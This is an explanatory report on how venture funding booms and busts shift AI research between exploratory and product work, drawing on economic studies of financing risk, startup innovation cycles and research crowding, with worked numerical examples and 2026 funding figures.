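# How venture funding cycles change the mix of exploratory and product AI research

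## What is exploratory AI research, and who pays for it?

Venture capital is money that investment funds put into young private companies in exchange for shares, which the funds plan to sell at a profit within a fixed number of years. The amount invested varies widely from year to year. US startups of all kinds raised $358.6 billion in 2021, less than half of that in 2023, and $412.7 billion in the first six months of 2026. These figures come from the second-quarter PitchBook-NVCA *Venture Monitor* (2026), a report by the data firm PitchBook and the trade association of American venture investors.

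AI companies now receive most venture funding, and some of them spend part of it on research, so swings in funding may affect what AI researchers work on. It is unclear whether more funding shifts the mix toward exploratory or product research. Investors with money to spare may pay for ideas that nobody else would support, but companies may also use that money to hire researchers away from open-ended work and have them improve products.

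In this report, exploratory research means work done to find out whether a direction works at all, when nobody can specify the result or its use in advance. Product research means work that a company chooses because it expects it to improve something it sells or will soon sell.

### Exploration and exploitation

Research on organisations has long drawn this contrast. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes "the exploration of new possibilities", which covers search, experimentation and risk taking, from "the exploitation of old certainties", which covers refinement, efficiency and execution. An organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and no particular competence, while one that only exploits stays with methods worse than the alternatives it never tried. Every organisation needs both, but they compete for the same scarce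 resources.

March argued that exploration tends to lose this competition because its returns are less certain, arrive later, and often benefit some other part of the organisation or the wider society. One of March's examples is basic research versus product development. The disadvantage grows over time, because a team that refines a known method sees results quickly and gets better at the method, so its next refinement yields more than a first attempt at something else. The organisation can end up keeping an inferior method it knows well over a superior one it has little experience with.

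March also simulated an organisation in which fifty members hold beliefs about thirty yes-or-no facts, and an official "code" records the accepted beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code shifts toward the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Eventually everyone agrees, rightly or wrongly. The shared beliefs ended up more accurate when members conformed slowly, because the code can improve only through people who still deviate from it. This is a reason to value slow conformity, but the model includes no investors or money, so it doesn't show whether venture booms speed conformity up.

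Exploratory research is narrower than what March calls exploration, which also includes new markets and new business relations. Research is exploratory because of how much is unknown when it starts, and it is product research because of why it was chosen, so a project can easily be both.

Two startups, Flapping Airplanes and Safe Superintelligence, do fairly pure exploratory work. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 with no near-term plan to make money. One of its early interests is training AI models on less data. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, described the work of his company, Safe Superintelligence, on a podcast as looking into "some ideas that I think are promising". *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026), a blog post that reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report by Kate Clark, covers both companies.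 Clark calls such companies neolabs, meaning startups that raise large sums for research before they have a product.

A product research team might try to cut the computing cost of each answer from a chatbot already on sale, or train a coding assistant to stop making the errors its customers complain about. Either job may be hard and require original ideas, but everyone involved knows from the start what success would look like and who would pay for it.

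Inception, a startup for which the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon raised $50 million, does not fit cleanly into either exploratory or product research. It develops diffusion models for text and code, which start from random noise and refine the whole output in steps, whereas a standard language model produces text piece by piece. Text and code generators have plenty of buyers, but whether diffusion could beat the standard method at generating them was an open question when investors funded the company.

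### How a venture fund works

Venture investors mostly manage other people's money. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and university endowments (the "limited partners") commit capital to a fund that lasts ten years. The managers invest it over the first few years, help the companies grow, and then need an exit, either a stock market listing or a sale to another company. Successful exits usually come seven to ten years after the investment, according to *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a review of the economic research by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021). That leaves little room for delay, since a fund that backs a company in the fund's third year and sells eight years later has overrun its ten years.

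The managers invest in rounds and can stop when the news is bad, a practice known as staged financing. Janeway and colleagues compare the rounds to a series of experiments, where each round buys the right, but not the obligation, to fund the next. The cost of the first experiment matters a great deal. When cloud computing arrived in 2006, startups could rent small amounts of computing power, and investors could learn cheaply whether a company was viable. Early-stage investment grew substantially as a result. Research that needs years of work before its first informative result does not give investors a cheap early test.

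A venture fund's returns come mostly from a few large successes. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies and hopes to triple its $100 million. Thirteen of the companies fail and six return double. Those six bring in $60 million, so the last company has to bring in $240 million, or 48 times the fund's investment in it. The fund's manager therefore looks for companies that could conceivably return that much, and has little interest in safe but modest gains. In Clark's report, Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital said of neolabs that "if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter."

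Real outcomes can be even more lopsided than the example. PitchBook-NVCA counted 874 exits by venture-backed US companies in the first half of 2026, worth $2.19 trillion in total. The listing of the rocket company SpaceX, at $1.7 trillion, made up more than three quarters of that value.

### Research that takes fifteen years

Venture investors accept a high failure rate, which suits exploratory research quite well, but the research can take longer than a fund has to return its investors' money. If a fund in its second year backed a programme that needed fifteen years to show whether it worked, the result would come in year seventeen, seven years after the money was due back.

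The required payoff also grows with the wait. For an investor who wants 25% a year, a dollar has to become about $6 after eight years and about $28 after fifteen. Then there are the rounds. If the programme needs fresh money every two years, it has to pass seven further funding decisions. Give it an 85% chance at each, independent of the others, and it survives all seven with a probability of 0.85⁷, or about 32%, even if the science is sound throughout. (Economists call the danger that a startup making good progress cannot raise its next round financing risk.)

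Venture funds can still pay for long research, because a fund can sell its shares in year eight or nine to somebody else who believes in the programme. But by then the researchers need something a buyer will value, such as a striking demonstration, a product, or at least a reputation, and they may well choose their problems accordingly. David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, which invested in Flapping Airplanes, told Clark of an interest in 22-year-olds who would spend the next ten years on the search for human-level AI. Ten years is a long horizon for most companies, and about the life of a venture fund.

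### The other payers

Until recently, startups did little exploratory AI research. The most ambitious AI work took place in universities or corporate laboratories such as Google's DeepMind, and startups looked for ways to make money from the results. Pete Sonsini of Laude Ventures told Clark that a venture-backed lab is "a new thing".

The profits of large established companies remain a major source of research funding. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, and Meta about $44 billion. These totals cover all subjects, not just AI, and much of the money pays for product development. Nobody has to sell a corporate laboratory by a set date, but its managers can redirect it whenever strategy changes.

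Government grants are smaller. The US National Science Foundation had a budget of about $9 billion in 2024 for all the sciences. Small companies can also apply to the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays for early research without taking shares in the company. Congress has renewed it through 2031, with reforms aimed at commercial use.

Philanthropy provides even less money, though it matters a good deal for work with no commercial value. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety research, offered $40 million in a call for technical proposals. That amount indicates the scale of a large philanthropic programme, not total giving.

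### How large the venture money is

Clark reported PitchBook's figure for US AI startup funding in 2025 as a record $222 billion, while PitchBook's mid-2026 report put it at $209.0 billion. Funding in 2026 had passed both figures by June. It reached about $427 billion by the end of September, based on the AI share reported by Dominguez (2026) in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. That total implies funding slowed sharply over the summer, to roughly $71 billion for July to September from an average of $178 billion a quarter in the first half.

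Estimates of worldwide venture funding vary by data provider. For startups of every kind in the third quarter of 2026, the total was $159 billion according to the database Crunchbase (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026), $170.9 billion according to the accounting firm KPMG (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026), and $187.2 billion according to the research firm CB Insights (Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026).

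| Count | Area and period | All startups | AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, in PitchBook-NVCA | US, 2025 | $319.2bn | $209.0bn |
| PitchBook, in PitchBook-NVCA | US, January–June 2026 | $412.7bn | $355.9bn |
| Dominguez | US, January–September 2026 | $515.8bn | about $427bn |
| CB Insights, in Kommersant | World, January–September 2026 | $698.3bn | $495.5bn |
| Crunchbase, in International Business Times | World, July–September 2026 | $159bn | $102bn |

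Five companies took 73% of US venture investment in the first quarter of 2026. They raised $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) for that quarter, out of a US total of $267.2 billion reported in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo (driverless taxis) and Databricks (data software). Worldwide, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the CB Insights figures. Together that is a third of all venture investment and 46% of venture investment in AI.

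Funding in the rest of the market has been close to flat. US rounds of less than $100 million, in all fields, totaled about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, based on applying PitchBook's percentages to its totals. An estimated 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in that half-year, a record pace, which makes this a hot market in the economists' sense. But a researcher seeking $5 million for an unusual idea is in a part of the market where funding has not doubled.

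### A venture boom is not an AI spending boom

Much of the money in these totals does not come from venture funds. US venture funds raised $374 billion from their own investors between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, which is less than startups took in during the first half of 2026 alone. The rest comes from other investors, including the hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and corporations that NVCA (2026), the trade association, counts as "nontraditional investors". Rounds with corporate investors made up 82.6% of US deal value in the first half of 2026, although that includes the whole round, not just the corporation's share.

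Some of the money goes to infrastructure rather than research. Crusoe, which builds data centres, raised $3.9 billion in the third quarter. In a commentary in the PitchBook report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan compared the largest AI investments to "private infrastructure finance".

A venture boom is a rise in the money that investors pay for shares in private startups. An AI spending boom is a rise in total spending on AI, including the chips and buildings that incumbents buy with profits or loans. The two often coincide, but in the first half of 2026 the spending boom made venture money scarcer for most startups. Corporate investors joined only 21.1% of US venture deals in that period, the lowest share in a decade, and PitchBook-NVCA attribute the decline partly to companies keeping their cash to cover their own soaring AI costs.

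The distinction matters because studies of AI publications commonly sort papers by the authors' employers, into universities and "industry". They group a paper from Google, which pays its researchers out of advertising profits, with a paper from a venture-funded startup. Employers also change category. xAI was a startup at the beginning of 2026, but SpaceX bought it, and by the summer it was part of a listed company. If industry papers become narrower during a boom, the cause may be venture money, established companies' profits, or a popular new technique.

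Timing alone cannot establish the effect of venture money. Janeway and colleagues cite studies of 46 new products, from automobiles to penicillin, in which many new firms appeared and most then vanished, well before a formal venture industry existed. Isolating the effect requires a change in the supply of venture money that has nothing to do with the technology. The United States had such a change in 1979, when a clarified rule allowed pension funds to put a small part of their assets into venture capital. The boom of 2026 is a much worse experiment because investors raised their bids when they expected AI companies to grow fast, so the money and the opportunities rose together.

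## Does abundant venture capital fund bolder work?

Startups that first raised venture capital in busy markets failed more often than those that first raised it in quiet ones, but the successful ones were worth more and held more patents. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found this pattern in two decades of American data. They argue that abundant money itself makes investors more willing to experiment, so the pattern doesn't only reflect money following good ideas. Their data cover venture-backed startups of every kind, not just AI companies, and end long before the current AI boom.

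### Financing risk

In *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf model financing risk, the danger that a healthy startup cannot raise its next round. They argue that this risk hurts the most innovative companies most.

An example with invented numbers shows why. An exploratory startup needs $10 million for a first experiment, which has a 10% chance of producing good news. After good news it needs another $30 million, and then it is worth $200 million. After bad news its investors stop, and lose only the first $10 million. Let q be the probability that the second round is available when the startup needs it, and suppose that the startup is worth nothing without it. The investors' expected profit, in millions of dollars, is then

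0.1 × q × (200 − 30) − 10 = 17q − 10.

A safe startup also costs $10 million, has an 80% chance of returning $16 million, and never needs a second round. Its expected profit is 0.8 × 16 − 10 = 2.8 million dollars, whatever q is.

| Expected profit ($ millions) | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory startup, in two rounds | +5.3 | −1.5 |
| Exploratory startup, all $40 million committed at the start | −20 | −20 |
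| Safe startup | +2.8 | +2.8 |

When money is easy to raise, the exploratory startup is a better investment than the safe one. If its chance of raising a second round falls to 50%, investing in it loses money on average, and a sensible investor backs the safe startup instead, even though the science is just as promising as before.

Investors could remove the risk by committing all $40 million at the start, but then they would spend the last $30 million even in the nine cases out of ten where the first experiment fails. A contract that released the $30 million only if the first experiment succeeded would be much better, with an expected profit of $7 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors can't rely on such contracts, because nobody can write down every future need and contingency. Results are also often inconclusive. In one of their examples, a biotech company tests a compound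 in mice, and the results may justify a trial in primates, more tests in mice, or closing the project.

A company with predictable prospects can protect itself from financing risk more easily. Its investors would rarely want to stop halfway, so they give up little by providing all the money at once. This risk therefore falls mainly on companies whose early experiments have uncertain outcomes.

Extra rounds make the problem worse. Suppose the exploratory startup raises its $30 million in two instalments of $15 million, with the same probability q at each. At q = 0.9, the expected profit falls from 5.3 to 3.6. The investment now loses money if q is below about 0.78, compared with 0.59 for a single later round.

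The investors in the model are rational, and there is always enough capital in total for every worthwhile project. But each investor can pay for only one round, so each has to guess what the others will do next. If everyone expects the others to hold back, backing the exploratory startup is a bad investment, so everyone holds back. The model assumes, rather than explains, the market's switches between investing and holding back, which follow a public signal that changes at random.

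Some evidence suggests that investors withdraw for reasons unrelated to a startup's prospects. A 2015 study by Richard Townsend, which Janeway and colleagues review, found that after the dot-com crash, venture firms with heavy investments in information technology became more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields. These fields included biotechnology, where the collapse in internet shares had very little bearing on whether a drug would work.

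### More failures and bigger successes

A high failure rate among startups from boom years could mean that investors lowered their standards or that they funded bolder, riskier projects. The size of the successes can help distinguish the two. Riskier projects should produce bigger successes than usual, while worse projects should produce successes that are no bigger than usual, and probably smaller.

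Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this on 12,285 US startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other startups that raised a first round in the same quarter. The table compares quarters above and below the median.

| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
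| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at flotation | $376m | $200m |
| Patents from the first three years (public companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years (public companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

These are raw averages, and share prices vary a lot from year to year. The regressions therefore compare companies in the same industry and, for the values, companies that went public in the same year. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of market activity is associated with a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 35% and, among companies that went public, a $54 million rise in value when they did so. The pattern also holds for the median company, which matters because busy quarters contain more startups, so their largest success would tend to be larger by chance alone.

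Much of the estimated effect of market activity on failure comes from the internet bubble. Excluding startups first funded in 1998–2000 reduces that effect from 0.137 to 0.057, while the effect on value hardly changes (0.214 with the bubble years, 0.225 without). Many of the extra startups funded during the bubble therefore failed, with no matching gain in the size of the successes, which suggests that a fair amount of the money went into projects that were simply bad. The milder cycles of the other years are more consistent with bolder investment.

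The patent results are consistent with this. When 10% more startups raised a first round in a quarter, those that later went public had about 2% more patents from their first three years, and each patent received about 1.5% more citations. However, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf matched patents only to the 11% of startups that went public, so these data don't show whether the additional failures were novel attempts or poor ones.

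### Money or opportunity?

Hot markets attract new investors, so the pattern could arise without any investor becoming bolder if experienced funds backed the big successes and newcomers backed the failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared each investor's hot-market deals with that investor's deals at other times. The effect on failure stayed almost the same, and about three quarters of the effect on value remained.

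Only investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years had clearly bigger successes in hot markets. Less experienced investors had as many additional failures but no detectable gain in value. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf could not calculate returns, but they suspect that only the experienced investors made money from their more novel investments.

Technology is harder to rule out as an explanation, since the arrival of the internet would have raised investment, failures and successes together. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed an outside change in the supply of money, like the 1979 pension rule, and used fundraising by buyout funds.

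Buyout funds borrow heavily to buy established companies with steady revenues, often in old industries. Pension funds and endowments, however, tend to decide how much to put into "private equity" as a whole, which includes both buyout and venture funds. When buyout funds raise a lot of money, venture funds usually do too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters before a startup's first round to predict how active the venture market would be in that quarter. They then looked only at the part of venture activity that buyout fundraising predicts. (Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.)

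The effect on failure rose slightly, from 0.137 to 0.151, and the effect on value more than doubled, from 0.214 to 0.461. The effects on patents and citations also persisted. If new technology were the whole explanation, these effects should have shrunk.

This supports a causal claim only if buyout fundraising has no other connection to how risky new startups are two years later. That assumption would fail if, for example, a long spell of optimism led pension funds to put more into buyouts and also made stock market investors keener on unproven technology. Nobody can fully test the assumption, but the instrument is still much more informative than observing that booms and inventions often coincide.

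Two other results fit the theory. Startups that raised money in active quarters were younger at their first round, and slightly fewer investors shared the round after controlling for its size. Investors share deals partly so that a startup has more backers to turn to if funding dries up, and they need this less when they expect money to be plentiful later.

### What happens in downturns

If abundant capital makes investors bolder, they should become more cautious in downturns. In *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) compared the patents of venture-backed companies with those of the whole US economy over four decades. Venture-backed companies produce better patents than average, but their innovation rises and falls with the economy even more than innovation in general does. Early-stage investment in startup hubs drives this swing among highly innovative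 venture-backed companies. In downturns, investors in the hubs are more likely to shift early-stage money toward less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), analyzes 2.68 million patents. In normal times, a venture-backed company's patent is 2.5 times as likely as an average patent from the same field and month to be among the 1% most cited. In recessions, it is only twice as likely. This version also measures how often patents cite academic papers, the closest thing in this literature to a measure of exploratory science. On that measure, the venture-backed advantage falls from 2 times to 1.6 times in recessions.

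The number of early-stage deals falls by about 30% in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals does not change measurably. The decline in patent quality is also confined to early-stage companies. A company that patents in both good and bad times does not produce worse patents in the bad times, so the decline comes from a change in the set of companies. Investors may pick less innovative companies in a recession, or the companies that first patent during one may be less innovative.

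Howell and colleagues give several reasons to think that the supply of money matters. Companies that had raised a round in the six months before a recession, and so still had cash, did not show the decline. The mix of industries receiving investment barely changed, although a recession reduces demand for consumer goods much more than demand for new drugs. Investors also gave a larger share of their deals to companies they had already backed, which left less for newcomers.

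All of this evidence is weaker than an experiment would be. Companies that raise money at the peak of a boom may have been stronger to begin with, and the paper does not rule out that changing opportunities played a role. Venture funding can also fall without a recession, as it did in the US between 2021 and 2023, when it more than halved. These results do not show how such a fall affects innovation.

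Established companies may do the opposite. Howell and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming, which found that listed companies shift from work that brings short-term profits toward exploratory work in recessions. A common explanation is that companies give up less profit by exploring when demand is weak. If the same holds in AI, a downturn could reduce exploratory research in startups and increase it in established companies, so a study that combines the two groups could easily find no overall change.

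### The case for herding and worse projects

Many accounts of venture booms are less flattering, describing too much money competing for too few good startups and investors who stop asking hard questions. Solid evidence supports at least the first claim. Janeway and colleagues report that Gompers and Lerner studied more than 4,000 ventures and found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised startups' valuations by 7% to 20%. Janeway and colleagues also cite evidence that funds started in booms earn lower returns.

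However, investors can pay high prices for bold projects. If they overpay for an excellent experiment, the fund does poorly, but the experiment still takes place, and people who care about the research rather than the returns may be quite happy with the result. Valuations and fund returns measure what investors paid relative to what they got, so they reveal very little about the kind of project funded.

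Herding is a more serious objection. It can be safer for fund managers to follow the crowd, because failing alone may hurt their reputations more than failing alongside everyone else. A boom need not reflect better ideas. In the *Venture Cycles* model, competing investors who screen startups without coordinating are enough to produce booms and busts.

Under the theory of financing risk, investors have good reason to herd. An early investor depends on later ones, so it makes sense to back whatever they are likely to favour. The value of q therefore differs between startups. In a boom centred on one kind of AI, it might be 0.9 for a company working on that kind and 0.5 for an equally promising company working on something else. In the example above, the favoured company is then worth +5.3 and the other −1.5. A boom can therefore encourage bold work and still crowd researchers onto one topic.

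The effect of additional money also depends on whether it funds more rounds or just larger ones. Janeway and colleagues discuss a 2021 paper by Bernstein and co-authors, who found that the growth of very large late-stage rounds after 2014 coincided with a drop in the number of startups receiving early-stage money. The drop was steeper in sectors that received more late-stage capital. In their model, a few late-stage investors with a lot of money make a small number of very large investments. Early investors then concentrate on the few startups likely to receive one, so they fund fewer approaches. If the money instead pays for more late-stage rounds, early experimentation increases.

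The 2026 boom has features of both cases. The concentration of US money in five companies looks like the model's bad case, but the record number of first rounds doesn't suggest a general fall in new startups. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured how hot the market was by the number of startups first funded, not by dollars invested, so their findings are a poor guide to the effect of investing another $50 billion in a company that already has plenty of money.

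Hot venture markets may be hard on startup workers. In *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, Bai (2025) studied changes in local venture funding that were plausibly unrelated to local conditions. More funding led startups to hire more people, but it also raised turnover. Jobs created in hotter markets ended sooner, and the people in them were more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years. Science and engineering workers who joined during a boom also gained seniority more slowly over the next two to five years. Riskier startups would be expected to have shorter jobs, so these results do not show that the projects were bad. But short jobs are a problem for research that depends on a team staying together for a decade.

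### How much of this applies to AI research?

Financing risk should apply quite directly to AI startups. Many raise money in rounds, and the step after a promising result often costs far more than the result did, because testing an idea at scale takes a lot of computing power. A lab that raised money in the spring of 2026 may need its next round in a much cooler market, and its founders and investors know this when they choose what to work on.

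However, first rounds in the 2013 study averaged $5.5 million, whereas Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million. A lab with several years of cash is less exposed to financing risk, but its investors have given up much of their option to stop. In the example, committing all $40 million at the start pays off only if success is worth more than $400 million, twice the original assumption. Investors who commit so much upfront must expect either a very large payoff or a chance to sell their shares at a higher price before anyone knows whether the research has succeeded.

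The patent measurements transfer much less well to AI research, because AI researchers often publish their ideas, or keep them secret, without patenting them. A careful experiment that shows a direction does not work may be good exploratory research, yet it produces nothing to patent. Even in the 2013 study, 40% of the companies that went public filed no patent in the three years after their first investment.

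It is also unclear how venture funding affects a company's patenting after the company receives it. A study from Cambridge Judge Business School found that funding had an insignificant or negative effect on patent output, and that investors use patents to identify promising companies. In Europe, however, Gill, Heller and Michel's *Enabling or accelerating?* finds that investment made startups without patents more likely to obtain a first one. The disagreement matters less for the studies of booms, which are mostly about which companies receive money. But it means that a patent from a venture-backed company may rest on research that someone else paid for earlier.

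Google, for example, was a bold investment in a novel company, but the venture money paid mainly for turning a research result into a business. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had already developed their search algorithm as graduate students at Stanford. When the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in 1999, Yahoo! and AltaVista already dominated search, and a partner at another venture firm, Bessemer, declined even to meet the founders. Sequoia's stake was worth $4 billion by 2005. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use the case to show how uncertain such investments are.

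Other companies are risky without doing any research. An online grocer in 1999 didn't know whether people would buy vegetables over the internet, and could easily have ended up worth either nothing or billions. The startup studies would rightly count it as an experiment because it tested something nobody knew, but it was not exploratory research in the sense used here. Much the same is true of an AI startup that applies an existing model to an untested market, and investors probably fund many of these when the venture market is hot.

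Lerner and Nanda (2020) warn in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that only a very narrow band of technologies meets venture investors' requirements, and that a small number of investors shape where much of the money goes. A higher q does not make research profitable if nobody will buy the result. In the example, exploratory work becomes a good investment at q = 0.9 because success is worth $200 million to a buyer. If success is worth $50 million, the expected profit is 2q − 10, which is negative even when the next round is certain (q = 1).

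In patent data, existing companies did not become less inventive during recessions, but new companies were less inventive than those that appeared in better times. If AI labs behave similarly, a bust would reduce exploratory research that could prove valuable mainly by preventing new labs from starting, and a survey of surviving labs would miss most of the loss.

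## Why might more money push researchers onto the same topics?

Even when investors take more risks, the teams they fund may all pick the same problem, so the range of research may not widen. Economists have proposed several reasons why this can happen even when every team chooses sensibly. Their models describe profit-seeking firms and scientists in general, not venture funds or AI labs, so they show only how a boom might narrow AI research. Finding out whether published research has actually narrowed requires measurement.

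### Ten teams and two problems

Suppose ten research teams each choose between two problems, A and B. One team is enough to solve either. Solving A pays 300 and solving B pays 60, and teams working on the same problem have equal expected shares of its prize.

Nine teams on A and one on B is a stable outcome because no team would gain by switching. Each team on A expects about 33 and would get only 30 by moving to B and splitting B's prize. The team on B expects 60 and would get only 30 by moving to A. Both problems get solved, but eight of the nine teams on A are unnecessary.

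Suppose nine teams work on problem A and one works on problem B, and a funding boom raises the prize for A to 1,000. If the team on B joins the others, each of the ten has an equal chance of winning, so it can expect 100. That is more than it can expect from B, so it moves, and no team gains by going back. Nobody solves B, even though nine of the ten teams on A add nothing, because one team is enough to solve it.

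| | Prize for A | Prize for B | Teams on A | Teams on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 300 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Only A's prize rises | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Both prizes rise in proportion | 1,000 | 200 | 9 | 1 |
| Only A's prize rises, and seven more teams arrive | 1,000 | 60 | 16 | 1 |

The last two rows show that the result depends on the relative size of the prizes and the number of teams. One team still works on B if a boom raises both prizes by the same proportion, or if it attracts so many new teams that A becomes crowded and B is the better choice. In AI, experienced researchers take years to train, so a sudden boom probably raises their salaries well before it raises their number.

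The share of value lost depends on whether the new prize reflects A's value to society. If solving A is worth 1,000 to society, the teams produce 1,000 out of a possible 1,060, a loss of about 6%. If A is still worth 300 and investors have only bid up its price, the teams produce 300 out of a possible 360, a loss of about 17%.

### Overcrowding in high-return areas

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) develops a much more general version of this argument. In its model, a fixed number of researchers choose among many problems, and those working on the same problem split the expected reward equally. The model assumes that a solution is worth as much to its inventor as to society. Researchers still crowd onto the same problems, so the crowding doesn't depend on the familiar problem that useful research often doesn't pay.

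Their simplest case has two researchers. One researcher working alone solves a problem with probability p. If both work on it, the probability that it is solved is q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work. If the better problem is worth z, the second researcher to join it adds (q − p)z to the expected total. But that researcher expects to receive qz/2, which is more than (q − p)z because joining also reduces what the first researcher can expect to receive.

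Suppose solving a problem is worth z = 3, and the chance of solving it is p = 3/8 with one researcher and q = 1/2 with two. If the two share the reward equally, the second researcher adds (q − p)z = 0.375 in expected value but expects to receive qz/2 = 0.75. Suppose another problem offers a lone researcher an expected 0.5. Both researchers choose the first problem, although the total expected value would be higher with one on each.

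The race to be first makes the crowding worse. A planner assigning researchers to problems would be in less of a hurry to solve a valuable one, because an unsolved problem is still there next year. Competing researchers have no reason to wait, because somebody else would get the reward. When one team succeeds, all the others on that problem have to switch to another and start again.

Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly estimate the loss. When researchers choose once and never move, a planner could do up to about 20% better than the market. When new problems keep arriving and switching is costly, one example with a spread of values based on patent data has the market achieving only 28% of the possible value. The market and the planner solve problems of the same total value in that version, so the whole loss is the cost of repeatedly moving researchers onto new problems.

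This crowding is wasteful only if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work or if switching topics takes substantial time or effort. If neither is true, everyone should work on the best problem until somebody solves it, and then move to the next. An AI researcher can probably move between two ways of training a language model quite easily, while entering a field with its own mathematics may take years. Crowding is therefore likely to do more harm when it leaves whole fields with few researchers than when it favours one method within a field.

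### Neglected alternatives

Researchers may also neglect a technology because it isn't in use yet. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2012) gives the example of the car industry, where nearly all research went into petrol vehicles for decades, although people widely expected a large future market for alternatives. Kortum (2012), in a *Comment* on that chapter, points out that an improvement to electric cars could not earn much before the cars had a mass market.

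In the model, a scientist divides time between today's technology and an alternative that may replace it later. An improvement to today's technology earns money at once, while an improvement to the alternative earns nothing until the switch, and by then someone else may have improved on it. The first inventor then gets nothing, because patent law does not generally require later inventors to pay royalties on the inventions they build on if their own work is sufficiently original. Society still benefits, since the later inventor started from a better version.

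The effect can be strong. In an example with invented numbers, the alternative has a 50% chance of taking over, each improvement raises quality by half, and the chance of success grows with the square root of the time spent. If nobody overtakes the scientist's work, the scientist spends 10% of their time on the alternative, as a planner would choose. If others overtake the work 80% of the time, the scientist spends less than 1% of their time on the alternative, while a planner would want about 15%.

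In a boom, more money probably lets rivals overtake each result sooner, which pushes scientists toward the current technology just when society would benefit from more work on the alternative.

However, the conclusion needs a strong assumption about how often technologies change. In the full model, which covers many products, Acemoglu proves that the neglect slows long-run growth if the technology behind a typical product gives way to its successor at least as often as scientists improve it. If switches are less frequent than that, moving a few scientists to alternatives would reduce growth. AI may well fall below this threshold, since the transformer, the network design behind most language models, dates from 2017 and researchers have improved it many times since.

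However, in the model, a neglected alternative can fall only so far behind, because it receives some improvements even when no one works on it. A research field that loses all its specialists may not improve this way, so it could fall further behind.

Differences between researchers partly counteract this crowding. Some have skills better suited to the alternative, some are more optimistic about it, and some enjoy working on what others ignore. Acemoglu shows that a modest number of such people can raise growth, even if they are not maximising their income. Their effect is presumably weaker when they work for companies that choose projects for profit.

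### Races toward quick results

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) presents a third model, with two distortions. Firms race toward easy but less valuable inventions, and they take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. General rewards for innovation correct neither distortion. Patents and prizes can even leave society worse off than no policy, according to an abstract of the paper reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017).

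Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, extend the idea to a field that suddenly becomes more lucrative. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6. Once either exists, the other loses half its value, so inventing the vaccine first yields a total of 10 + 3 = 13, compared with 6 + 5 = 11 for inventing the drug first.

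Now suppose the drug is twice as easy to find. A patient firm without rivals expects to earn both rewards, so it starts with the vaccine. A firm with 99 equal rivals has only a 1% chance of making the second invention, so it cares mostly about the first. An hour spent on the drug is twice as likely to succeed as an hour spent on the vaccine, and 2 × 6 is more than 1 × 10, so the firm works on the drug.

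If all rewards rise in proportion and the number of firms stays the same, these choices do not change. The distortion arises because higher rewards attract more firms. In the ten-team illustration, new teams took up problem B, which would otherwise have been neglected, but solving one problem there did not make the other less valuable. The race is wasteful only if the quick result makes the slow one less valuable and society would have been better off with the slow one first. When quick results help researchers reach harder ones, racing toward them may do little damage.

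Bryan and colleagues looked for this pattern in pharmaceutical projects during the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Vaccines made up 46% of projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 19% afterwards. Companies kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate but started far more projects of other kinds. The arrival of inexperienced firms explains only part of the change, because the share choosing a vaccine also fell among firms with relevant experience, from 76% to 51%.

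This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the spreading pandemic also made quick treatments more urgent. They estimated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under an ideal allocation. But only a small part of that gap remained when they assumed that firms could capture the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore seems to have mattered much less than vaccine makers earning only a fraction of what vaccines are worth to society.

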